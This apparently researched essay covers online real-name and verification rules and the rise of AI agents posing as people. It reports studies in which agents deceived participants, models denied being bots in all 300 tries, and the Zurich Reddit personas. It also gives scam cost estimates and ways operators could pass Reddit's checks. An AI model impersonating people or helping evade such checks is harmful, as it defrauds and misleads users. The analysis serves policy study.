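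Tracing offenders by internet address can fail, because a careful offender can use a proxy or somebody else's computer. The judges conceded this but replied that a careful offender could also borrow a registration number. The two methods differ more in whom they identify. Sites log everyone's internet address, but linking an address to a name normally takes a further request about a particular post. Under the Korean law, sites collected and kept the names of everyone who posted, before anyone had done anything wrong. The scheme therefore meets the test for mass surveillance set out earlier, even though other users saw only nicknames.

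South Korea kept some identity checks after the ruling. Lee reports that teenagers and their parents still had to verify their names for online games, and that media sites still couldn't accept anonymous comments during election campaigns. Public bodies also had to verify the identities of people who posted on their message boards. A man who had tried to post on several of these boards in 2019, including that of the National Human Rights Commission, challenged the requirement and lost by five votes to four in 2022.

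Choi explains the majority's reasons in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution*. Public boards deal mostly with matters of public interest and are open to anyone, so the majority thought users should accept more responsibility there. It also held that checking identities beforehand would protect the boards better than deleting posts or punishing their authors afterwards, although the court had found those remedies sufficient for private sites in 2012. The four dissenters answered that anonymity needs the strongest protection where people discuss public business. They have a good point, since a resident who wants to complain about a district office may have to give her name to that office first. A fifth vote against the rule would not have struck it down, because the court needs six votes to strike down a law.

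### Google+ and Facebook reject the wrong people

Companies made similar rules without a law requiring them. When Google opened its social network Google+ in June 2011, it told people to use the name that their friends, family or co-workers usually called them. Within weeks it had suspended many accounts whose names looked invented. Some owners had written under the same pseudonym for years and were better known by it than by their legal names. Others were using their real names, which were unusual. After months of protest, Google announced in January 2012 that it would accept a pseudonym if the user could show that it was established, for example by having a following elsewhere. In July 2014 it dropped its restrictions on names and apologised.

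Facebook's rule was older and lasted longer. Users had to give their name as it appeared on a credit card or student ID, but the company normally asked for proof only when something made it suspicious. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that one man who had to prove his identity shared the name of the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Angela Wesselman ran all her invented profiles while this rule was in force. A company that looks for strange names will stop some honest people and miss impostors who choose ordinary ones.

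The mistakes could have political consequences. In November 2010, on the day of Egypt's parliamentary elections, Facebook removed "We are all Khaled Said", an Egyptian page named after a man killed by police, because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page had more than 400,000 fans and was asking them to document election fraud. Facebook restored it after someone in the United States agreed to stand in as administrator. Caragliano adds that government agents could use the rule against activists by reporting their pseudonyms to Facebook.

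In September 2014 Facebook locked out hundreds of users in San Francisco's drag community, along with others whose names didn't match their documents. One person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. Chris Cox, a senior executive, apologised that October and said the company wanted people to use their everyday names, which didn't have to be their legal names. Native American users whose names reviewers thought implausible had the same trouble. In December 2015 Facebook began testing a procedure that required people to give a reason when they reported a name, and let the people they reported explain their circumstances, such as hiding from an abuser.

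These changes made the rule less harmful, but they also show how little it could establish. Once a company accepts the names people use in everyday life, it has to judge which names they really use, and an impostor's online friends may sincerely confirm a false one. Facebook estimated in 2012 that about 8.7% of its accounts were fake, or roughly 87 million on a network of a billion users. The rule didn't keep impostors off the site, though there might have been more fake accounts without it.

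### Names that last and names that everyone can see

*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties of an identity that arguments over names tend to conflate. An identity is traceable if somebody can link it to a real person, durable if it is hard to replace with a new one, and connected if other people can link what its owner writes to other parts of the owner's life. The Korean law made users' identities traceable, but readers still saw nicknames. Facebook's rule also made identities connected, because colleagues and relatives could see the same name.

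The *Huffington Post*, an American news site, changed its identity rules for commenters twice. Until December 2013, commenters could pick any name and easily return under another. From then on, new users had to confirm their accounts through Facebook, although they could still post under a pseudonym. In June 2014, the site moved its comments to Facebook's system, which displayed people's Facebook names and pictures. Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments from before, between and after the two changes.

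The researchers measured the complexity of the comments' language as a rough sign of whether people were giving reasons. Long words, words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and words of certainty such as "absolutely" lower it. The score was highest in the middle period, when people had lasting pseudonyms. To check that this wasn't just because trolls had left, the researchers looked at 47,657 people who had commented both before and after the first change. Their average score rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, earlier research on debates in the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from government and opposition parties. After the second change, the score fell among a smaller group of 8,805 people whom the researchers could follow.

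Complex comments can still be abusive, so these scores don't measure abuse. But conference notes on snurb.info, which cover offensive language in the same collection of comments, report that the period of lasting pseudonyms was also the most civil. Moore and colleagues couldn't rule out that the site changed how it moderated comments at the same time. Many people also stopped commenting.

A lasting pseudonym probably helps because its owner has a reputation to lose. Someone who has spent two years becoming known as a sensible commenter can't insult everyone and start afresh without losing that reputation, whether or not her employer knows her name. Moore and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that when the *Huffington Post* did show people's names, some commenters began writing for their Facebook friends and stopped trying to persuade strangers who disagreed with them.

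Some people are more aggressive under their own names. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website. Commenters could hide their names from the public, and 29% did. Comments by people who showed their names contained slightly more insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust, very roughly two or three more per hundred comments, against an average of 37. The difference was greatest in controversial petitions, in those connected with a scandal, and among people who wrote about fairness.

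Rost and colleagues argue that this happens because people who attack a politician or company over a petition often believe they are punishing wrongdoing, so they aren't ashamed and may want the credit. The study can't establish that showing a name causes aggression, because people chose whether to show theirs. Even those who hid their names had given them to the website, so the result doesn't show how people behave when nobody can trace them. It does count against the idea that a visible name is enough to make people polite.

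Other comparisons found less abuse when commenters' identities were visible. Campus Technology's *U Houston Research* (2014) reports that Arthur Santana found vulgar, racist, profane or hateful language in 53% of anonymous comments on newspaper sites, and significantly less where people had to identify themselves. In Cho and Kwon's Korean data, 10.7% of comments from people who logged in with a social media account were abusive, against 17.0% from those who didn't. But Santana compared different newspapers, and the Korean commenters chose how to log in, so those planning to be abusive had a reason not to attach their profiles. An early experiment avoided this problem by assigning computer science students to different conditions. According to the Coral Project's *The Real Name Fallacy*, the students swore more on average in online chats, but the researchers found no difference between groups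 with and without names.

Lasting pseudonyms therefore look like the best rule for civil conversation, and they don't require the public to know anyone's name. They are much less useful against catfishing. Joan Sue Greene was a lasting pseudonym, and her friends trusted her because Alex had spent two years sending kind messages under that name. The *Huffington Post* made its pseudonyms last by relying on Facebook, which tried to learn every user's real name. A site that wants lasting pseudonyms without collecting real names needs another way to stop people from coming back under a new name.

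### What a blue badge meant

A verified badge, a mark on a profile showing that the platform has checked something about the account holder, seems to avoid the problems of a general name rule because only people who want one have to be checked. Twitter introduced its badge in 2009, soon after Tony La Russa, the manager of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, sued the company over an account that impersonated him. The first badges went to public figures and organisations at particular risk of impersonation. Twitter confirmed who ran the account, which gave fans who found two accounts in La Russa's name a way to tell them apart.

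This worked for famous people because readers expected them to have a badge. It didn't help people deceived by a persona like Lennay, an unknown student whom nobody expected to have one. Users also read the badge as more than proof of identity. In 2017, after Twitter verified an organiser of the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, many users took it as an honour. Twitter suspended new applications and acknowledged that people interpreted verification as an endorsement.

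Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on November 9 it began selling its blue verification tick to subscribers for $7.99 a month without checking who they were. Impostors immediately bought ticks for accounts in the names of politicians, athletes and companies. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly apologised for the confusion, and its share price fell by more than 4% the next day, although other drug companies' shares fell too. Twitter suspended sales within days. When it resumed them in December, it required a phone number, reviewed accounts and introduced a gold mark for businesses.

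A badge is informative only to the extent that a genuine account is more likely to have it than an impostor's. Under the old system, an impostor had very little chance of getting a badge for La Russa's name, so readers learned a lot from seeing one. Once anyone could buy a badge for $7.99 a month, readers learned mainly that the holder had paid for it. A scam operation could have bought badges for forty profiles for about $320 a month, less than the price of five of the bought identities that Gressel and colleagues describe.

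For the first few months, Twitter's paid badge was worse than no badge. Twitter had taught people for 13 years that a blue tick meant a checked identity, and subscribers' ticks looked the same as the old ones, so readers relied on a check that nobody had done. A person who sees no badge at least has a reason to look for other evidence.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms. It found that X deceived users by calling accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them. Its two other findings concerned X's records of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission stressed that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but does forbid them from claiming to have done so when they haven't. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February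 2026.

That is a sensible limit, because it lets a platform offer a weak check as long as readers can tell how weak it is. Meta's badges will be a practical test of this, since Meta vouches for a name with its paid badge but not with its free one.

### A national ID for Filipino users

In 2026 the Philippines' Department of Information and Communications Technology revived the idea of checking everyone by proposing that social media users should need a Philippine National ID. *Tech professionals warn of privacy risks in proposed ID rule for Meta, users* (Sanz, 2026) reports that the department calls this the "safest" way to verify a user's age. The government had blamed social media and online games for a series of school shootings, so its argument is more about protecting children than stopping impostors.

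The Computer Professionals' Union, a Filipino group, argues that the rule would take away the right to anonymity and could become a tool for mass surveillance. It points to the country's SIM Registration Law, which made people register their identity to use a SIM card. The government promised the law would stop cybercrime and scams, but the union says it did not.

A rise in reported crime after the law would not prove that registration failed, because there might have been more scams without it. Similarly, a small fall in malicious comments didn't prove that the Korean law had worked. But the government made the promise, and it should have evidence that the first scheme worked before extending the idea to everyone's social media accounts. People can also get around both schemes by paying somebody else to register.

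The department has a stronger argument on age. A 12-year-old can get past most websites by typing in a false date of birth, but she would find it much harder to produce an adult's ID. To keep her out, though, a platform only needs to know whether a user is old enough. If it receives the whole ID, it also learns the name of every adult who passes.

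## What changes when the impersonator is a machine?

A national ID check would show that a real adult opened an account, but not that the adult writes its messages. This mattered little for most of the history of catfishing, because a person had to write the messages. An AI agent doesn't have the human limits that exposed earlier impostors, so some of the old clues no longer work.

### Photographs, calls and meetings

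An image generator can produce a face that belongs to nobody, so investigators can't trace the photos to a real person like Reba. It can also produce new pictures of the same face on request, without help from an old classmate.

Scam operations already use AI to fake faces and voices. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and at least three-quarters described synthetic faces or voices as routine, including to keep a persona looking the same across platforms. Careful operators therefore don't need to steal pictures, though lazy ones may still do so.

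The same insiders described short video calls with a swapped face as routine too. DiResta describes how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with his finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Agreeing to a video call is now very weak evidence of identity, though refusing one is still suspicious. These cases don't show how well an AI agent would manage a long call unaided. Scam workers sat behind the swapped faces, and Gressel and colleagues allowed only text in their experiment.

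Meeting in person remains a good test because an agent has no body. Its operator can send a person in its place, and DiResta mentions a service called RentAHuman through which agents give people tasks in the physical world. But a stand-in costs money each time and has to be near the target, so people who insist on meeting early still limit how many people one operator can deceive. This test doesn't help on a forum where nobody expects to meet.

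### Can people tell from the conversation?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a three-party version run by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. A judge chats by text with two hidden partners at once, knowing that one is a person and the other a program. After five minutes the judge has to pick the person. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

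Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with that instruction, was the human, rather than the real person, 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%.

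Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. So judges could often recognise a model's default manner, but an operator can change that manner with a paragraph of instructions. The judges also weren't especially good at the task, since they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over a person 23% of the time.

More time didn't clearly help. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, and judges still picked LLaMa as the human 56% of the time and GPT-5 59% of the time. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but because the models differ, the extra ten minutes may not be the reason. The students did slightly better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus, an option strangers on a dating app usually don't have.

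Judges also tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models won because they made the kinds of mistakes people make. This undermines an old way to catch a liar, which is to wait for a mistake in the story, because an agent's mistakes can make it seem more human. Kaycee's defenders, for example, thought nobody could invent so much without slipping up.

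Unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, the people Gressel and colleagues tested weren't looking for a machine. They were told the study was about how people form relationships online, and were asked to text two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic.

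The agent needed supporting software to pass as a texting partner. Each day it started from a new prompt containing its life story, the day's plan, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. The software split its replies into short messages, added small typos and waited before sending them. When a chat went quiet, a model judged whether the participant would welcome another message or had already said goodnight.

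On the seventh day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% (about ten) installed it for the agent and 18% (about four) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the agent, and most sent it well over half of their messages. One described the conversations as "almost addictive".

The experiment shows that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week, even with people who have every opportunity to notice its mistakes. It doesn't show that agents are better than professional scammers. The human partners did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, without months of practice, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing an app is also a much smaller favour than sending someone your savings.

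It forgot one participant's name and at times introduced itself again. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. One participant asked outright whether their partner was using AI to answer, then believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as people reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away. But hindsight alone doesn't explain their accuracy, because guessing without evidence would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The participants must have had useful clues all week and not used them, because they had no reason to suspect either partner.

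Someone who suspects they are talking to a machine and can reread a week of messages may judge much more accurately than Jones and Bergen's judges did in five minutes. But most people on a social platform aren't checking for machines, and a platform that tells them all to be suspicious will also make them suspicious of one another.

Asking a model whether it is a bot is unreliable, because its operator may have told it to lie. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being a bot in any of the 300 attempts. By contrast, the agent that answered for its owner in DiResta's WhatsApp group promptly admitted it when someone asked.

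### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers didn't tell the users or the moderators that AI had written the comments.

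*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary of its results, describes three approaches. In one, the models received only the post. In another, they also received a separate model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's posting history. The third used a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and chose one by comparing them in pairs. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content.

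The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that the posters hadn't later deleted. Comments written without personal information won deltas 17% of the time and those written with it 18%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' direct replies. Comments from the model trained on past winning comments won deltas 9% of the time. So guessing people's personal characteristics, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made almost no difference to how persuasive the comments were.

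The size of the advantage over humans is less certain. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, just under 8%, but the two counts cover different sets of comments. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) criticises the team for not controlling for bots and trolls among the forum's users, so some of the users the models persuaded may have been models themselves.

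The team reports that no user raised the possibility of AI in reply to these comments, which matters more for telling agents from people. Reddit did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts according to Alpert and Adams, although the order of events is unclear. It either failed to detect the other 13 or failed to act on them.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and users were furious. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the comments. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. Another criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

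The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

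The Zurich researchers were right that a downloaded copy can't show how people respond when they believe they are talking to a person. But Gressel and colleagues also deceived people about who they were talking to, using volunteers who had agreed to join a study, knew the researchers were withholding some details, and could delete their data afterwards. The Zurich team also falsely told its profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

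The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, but its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologised again and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

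### From one persona to thousands

Alex could be Joan only while he was awake and online. An agent can answer at any hour, and the Zurich and WhatsApp researchers both had to slow theirs down. Zurich's Reddit accounts usually waited about 15 minutes before commenting, and the WhatsApp agent went offline at night. Replying to everything within two seconds may still give an agent away, but its operator can prevent this with a timer.

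Agents can also play a persona's friends, whom Angela Wesselman had to play herself. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and vary what they write, with little human oversight. Older software for finding coordinated accounts looks for behaviour too similar to be coincidental, such as many accounts posting the same text at the same time. Agents that write in their own styles and at irregular hours can evade this software.

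Much of what Schroeder and colleagues say about swarms is a forecast, which they distinguish from what has already happened. Having more accounts also doesn't guarantee more influence. The researchers point out that Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, partly because 1% of users saw 70% of its posts.

Simpler networks already exist, however. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 US election and had produced over 130,000 posts, or about 190 each. Anthropic found a commercial operation that used Anthropic's model Claude both to write for fake accounts and to decide when those accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. An operation that delegates those decisions to a model needs fewer people to run each account.

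Digg, a site where users vote on links, reopened in early 2026. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the company noticed such accounts within hours, according to 9to5Mac. Spammers had discovered that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Chowdhry reports in *Digg* that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors. The company closed the open beta in March and laid off most of its staff.

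Reuters reports that Mezzell also admitted Digg had failed to attract enough people away from established rivals. So the bots weren't the only reason for the closure, and the company hasn't shown how many votes they cast. But the case illustrates a harm that has little to do with catfishing. Users could no longer assume each vote came from a different person, and causing that didn't require anyone to befriend them or keep up a false life story.

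### What a day of conversation costs

The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models through APIs. They gave no figures, but a rough calculation shows why this could be true and how easily it could change. Suppose an operation wants to replace one worker who keeps up forty conversations in a 12-hour shift.

| Assumption | Figure | Basis |
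|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 | Insiders describe dozens per worker |
| Messages the persona sends in each | 20 a day | Half of the 40 turns in a typical day of Gressel and colleagues' sample dialogues |
| Length of a message | 20 words, or about 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) | The WhatsApp agent's limit was 10 to 30 words |
| Text the model rereads before each message | 3,000 tokens | A guess at the length of the life story, plan, summaries and recent messages |
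| Price of the model | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | Illustrative, in line with a capable commercial model in 2025 |
| Summaries, checks and other extra work | Doubles the bill | A guess |
| The worker's keep | $10 a day | A guess at food, a bed and guards for a trafficked worker who gets no pay |

The worker sends 800 messages, one every 54 seconds. To send the same number, the model writes 24,000 tokens for $0.36 and reads 2.4 million for $7.20. Doubling the total gives about $15 a day, 50% more than the worker costs. Nearly all the money goes on rereading the conversation, which the model does to keep track of who it is talking to.

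A model at a tenth of the price would cut the bill to about $1.50 a day, which is less than the cost of keeping a worker. An operation that paid its staff $30 a day would save money even with the more expensive model. Gressel and colleagues examined a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, of whom 87%, or roughly 260, did this kind of work. Under these assumptions, their keep would cost $2,600 a day, compared with about $390 for the cheaper model. Using the model would also remove the need for a dormitory that police could raid.

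The saving changes who is worth deceiving. A month of conversation with one target costs $7.50 in the worker's upkeep, or about $1.10 with the cheaper model. If one target in a hundred eventually hands over $200, the operation takes in an average of $2 per target, so it would lose money with the worker and make money with the model. People with modest savings, whom a compound would now drop in the first few days, could become profitable targets.

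That calculation leaves out the cost of the profile. If the operation buys an identity for $70 to $100 and uses it for forty conversations before the platform closes it, each conversation costs roughly $2 more, and the scheme loses money again. When conversation is this cheap, the price of renting or buying an identity can determine whether a scam is profitable.

### Deception under an honest name

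Real-name rules and photo checks are meant to catch a mismatch between an account and the person behind it. Some of the agents described here would produce no mismatch. The one in DiResta's group chat wrote under its owner's real name, from his real account. The Zurich accounts had made-up usernames, but so do most people on Reddit. Their false claims were about having survived abuse or being Black, and a platform couldn't have detected them by verifying each account's legal name.

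DiResta distinguishes two problems that AI agents create. In what she calls Sybil collapse, one person can run a thousand convincing agents, so votes, reviews and petitions no longer show how many people are behind them. In attribution collapse, others can't tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, acting on a person's instructions or replacing that person's judgement with its own. Checks designed for catfish deal mainly with impersonation. They would have done little about MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, because its readers needed to know who was responsible for it, which even a convincing profile photo wouldn't have shown.

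### One account, several writers

Even a perfect identity check at sign-up can't show who is typing later. Scam compounds exploited this before they had AI agents. Once a worker has gained a target's trust, a senior colleague takes over the conversation to get the money, and the target believes the same person is still writing.

A platform could repeat the check, but this would annoy honest users long before it stopped a determined operator. With one check a day, the agent in the cost example could send 800 messages between checks. A check before every message would require a person to be present, but that person could still send whatever the software had written. Porcelli accepts a similar limit in his proposal for a web where people vouch for their browsers. His proof would establish that a person is behind a visitor to a site, but not that the person is reading it, and the site could still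 contain machine-written text.

Many accounts are not clearly either human or machine. Gressel and colleagues' insiders described several ways of sharing the work with ChatGPT. A worker might write a message and have the model polish it or translate it into Portuguese. Another might paste in the whole conversation and ask for a reply. In some trials, one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. The person contributes less in each case, but there is no obvious point at which the account stops being human.

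Honest people use the same tools. Someone who sells furniture in a language she barely speaks may have a model write all her messages, and a shy man on a dating app may ask for help with his first one. Schroeder and colleagues note that such tools, if disclosed, could help people who lack time or language skills take part in civic life. After the incident in DiResta's group chat, the moderator made the chat humans-only. That rule clearly excludes an agent that answers while its owner is asleep, but it is less clear whether the owner may paste in a reply written by the same model.

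Software can make it easier to deceive people, but using it isn't deceptive in itself. Platforms can more usefully ask whether a person approved a particular message, how many accounts that person runs, and who is accountable for any harm. Approval alone doesn't show whether an account is dangerous. A scam worker who approves every message is as dangerous as one who lets the software send them. A clearly disclosed agent that books restaurant tables may be harmless even if no person approves its messages.

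### Trust and payment

A romance scammer still has to spend days or weeks winning somebody's trust, even when a machine writes the messages. This takes less labour than it used to, but the scammer can't rush it much, because a target who receives an investment tip on the first evening is likely to be suspicious. The delay gives friends, relatives and platforms time to notice. It doesn't protect against every kind of machine deception, since the Reddit comments changed minds without a long friendship and a fake vote on Digg needed no trust.

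The scam is hard to detect during that time because its early messages are friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations through three commercial content filters, and none was flagged for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but only because it misclassified innocent remarks as offences such as harassment. Meta's filter, by contrast, flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats. The researchers recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. This would require a company to analyse a great many private messages, most of them between people who have done nothing wrong, and scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps anyway.

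The scammer also still has to get paid. The insiders said compounds reserve this stage for experienced staff, who persuade the target to put money into a fake investment site and then invent fees when the target tries to withdraw it. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling this stage after software has taken over the rest, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. An operation with thousands of agents could then have too few experienced people to collect the money.

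Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, and that the authorities catch fewer than one in 2,000 perpetrators. But the money has to leave the target's account before it can be laundered, so a bank that delays an unusual first transfer to an investment site can prevent the loss without finding out whether a person or a program recommended the site.

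## Can platforms challenge only the accounts that look automated?

A bank can stop a payment, but fake comments and votes involve no payment, so platforms have to deal with the accounts themselves. In 2026 Reddit and X began asking accounts to prove that a person is present, but only if they behave like software. Most users never have to prove anything, which avoids the Korean court's objection that checking everyone treats all citizens as potential wrongdoers. But the platform has to flag the right accounts and give them a challenge that a person can pass and an agent can't.

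### Reddit's human verification

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the company's scheme on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land (2026), Reddit was already removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before anyone saw their posts. It also labels bots that follow its rules. Human verification is for other accounts that show signs of automation but may well belong to people.

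To find accounts that may be automated, Reddit's tools look at how quickly an account tries to write or post, along with other account information, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Reddit also considers user reports and wants to include informal comments that call an account a bot. Huffman said checks would be rare. An account that fails one may be restricted.

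Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that for now the check runs on the user's own device, through Face ID or a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password). Reddit is also considering outside biometric services such as World ID, which aim to show that each account belongs to a different person without giving Reddit the person's name. It would use government documents only where the law requires them, as in the UK and Australia. Huffman called using these documents the least secure and least private option.

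Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Huffman also promised that no system Reddit uses will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or the user's Reddit name and activity to an outside company. Reddit's existing age check in the UK suggests how this could work. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, the identity company Persona examines a photo or document and keeps it for at most seven days, while Reddit keeps only the result and the date of birth.

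The scheme doesn't ban people from posting AI-written text. Huffman finds such writing annoying but expects it to become normal, and he lets each community set its own rule. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he says he wants to establish "ass in seat", meaning that a human is using Reddit right now, whatever tools they use.

The Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview might have met that standard, because the person who checked each reply could also have touched a fingerprint reader.

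### X's liveness check

X introduced its check after a summer of removing accounts. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). It posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, and Montti (2026) describes them in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* as a look at how AI spam adapts. Ngugi (2026) reported in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* that by September the crackdown was increasingly catching genuine users as well.

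In October X began letting users it suspected of automation show that they were human. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X as saying it may ask for a liveness check after "unusual or automated-looking activity". Hutchinson points out that a wave of the hand, the planned alternative to a selfie video or Face ID, could be less intrusive. A liveness check is much better than losing the account for someone X has wrongly suspected, provided she has a suitable device and is willing to use it.

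Neither company appears to have published how many accounts it has challenged, how many passed, or how many of those that failed belonged to people. X's 42,000 removals came before the liveness check, and Reddit's 100,000 removals a day came before human verification. A count of removals also leaves out the bots a company missed and doesn't separate the people it removed by mistake from the bots.

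### What a pass proves

A passkey check on Reddit would work roughly like this:

1. When the user sets up the passkey, her phone creates two linked keys. It gives Reddit the public key and keeps the private one.
2. When Reddit wants to check the account, it sends the phone a random number.
3. The phone asks for her face, her fingerprint or, often, just a PIN. If that matches, the phone signs the number with the private key.
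4. Reddit uses the public key to confirm the signature.

Reddit receives no face or fingerprint data, only confirmation that somebody unlocked a device that holds the key. This protects users' privacy, but it makes the check weak evidence. PPC Land points out that the same passkey could be used repeatedly, and Reddit couldn't tell whether one person or several were behind the accounts. The worker running forty Elena accounts could approve all of them with the same fingerprint.

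| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | What the platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | Somebody approved the request on a device | Whether the same person approved it for other accounts, and who writes the posts | The device's confirmation |
| Selfie video | A living face was in front of the camera, if the software judged correctly | Who writes the posts, and whether the person has other accounts, unless the platform compares faces | A video of the face |
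| Hand wave | A living hand was in front of the camera, on the same condition | Who writes the posts, and whether the person has other accounts | A video of the hand |

Video checks also accept some fakes and reject some real people. *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, AWS's guide to a service it sells to other companies, explains that the software gives each video a confidence score and each company chooses the score needed to pass. A higher threshold stops more deepfakes and recordings but turns away more real people.

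A simple approval may cost an attacker very little. Suppose a spammer runs 50,000 accounts, in line with the tens of thousands that Digg banned, and a platform challenges each account once. If each approval takes ten seconds, the whole set takes about 139 hours, or about twelve 12-hour shifts. At the $10 a day assumed earlier for a trafficked worker, the labor costs about $120, or a quarter of a cent per account.

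Challenges would cost an operator more if they arrived at unpredictable times and expired quickly, because someone would have to be ready day and night to answer them. They will also remove accounts that nobody is monitoring. But an operation that already has staff can answer them with little extra work.

### Can agents pass the older tests?

For most of the web's history, sites challenged visitors they suspected of being automated with a puzzle called a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). The first ones showed distorted text. As software got better at reading it, designers distorted it further, until people struggled too. The United Nations University cites research in which people failed 8.66% of text puzzles at the first attempt, and nearly 30% when answers were case-sensitive.

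By 2023, bots had overtaken people on many kinds of CAPTCHA. A study that year found that its human participants were 50% to 85% accurate, while bots in published attacks were 85% to 100% accurate, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026).

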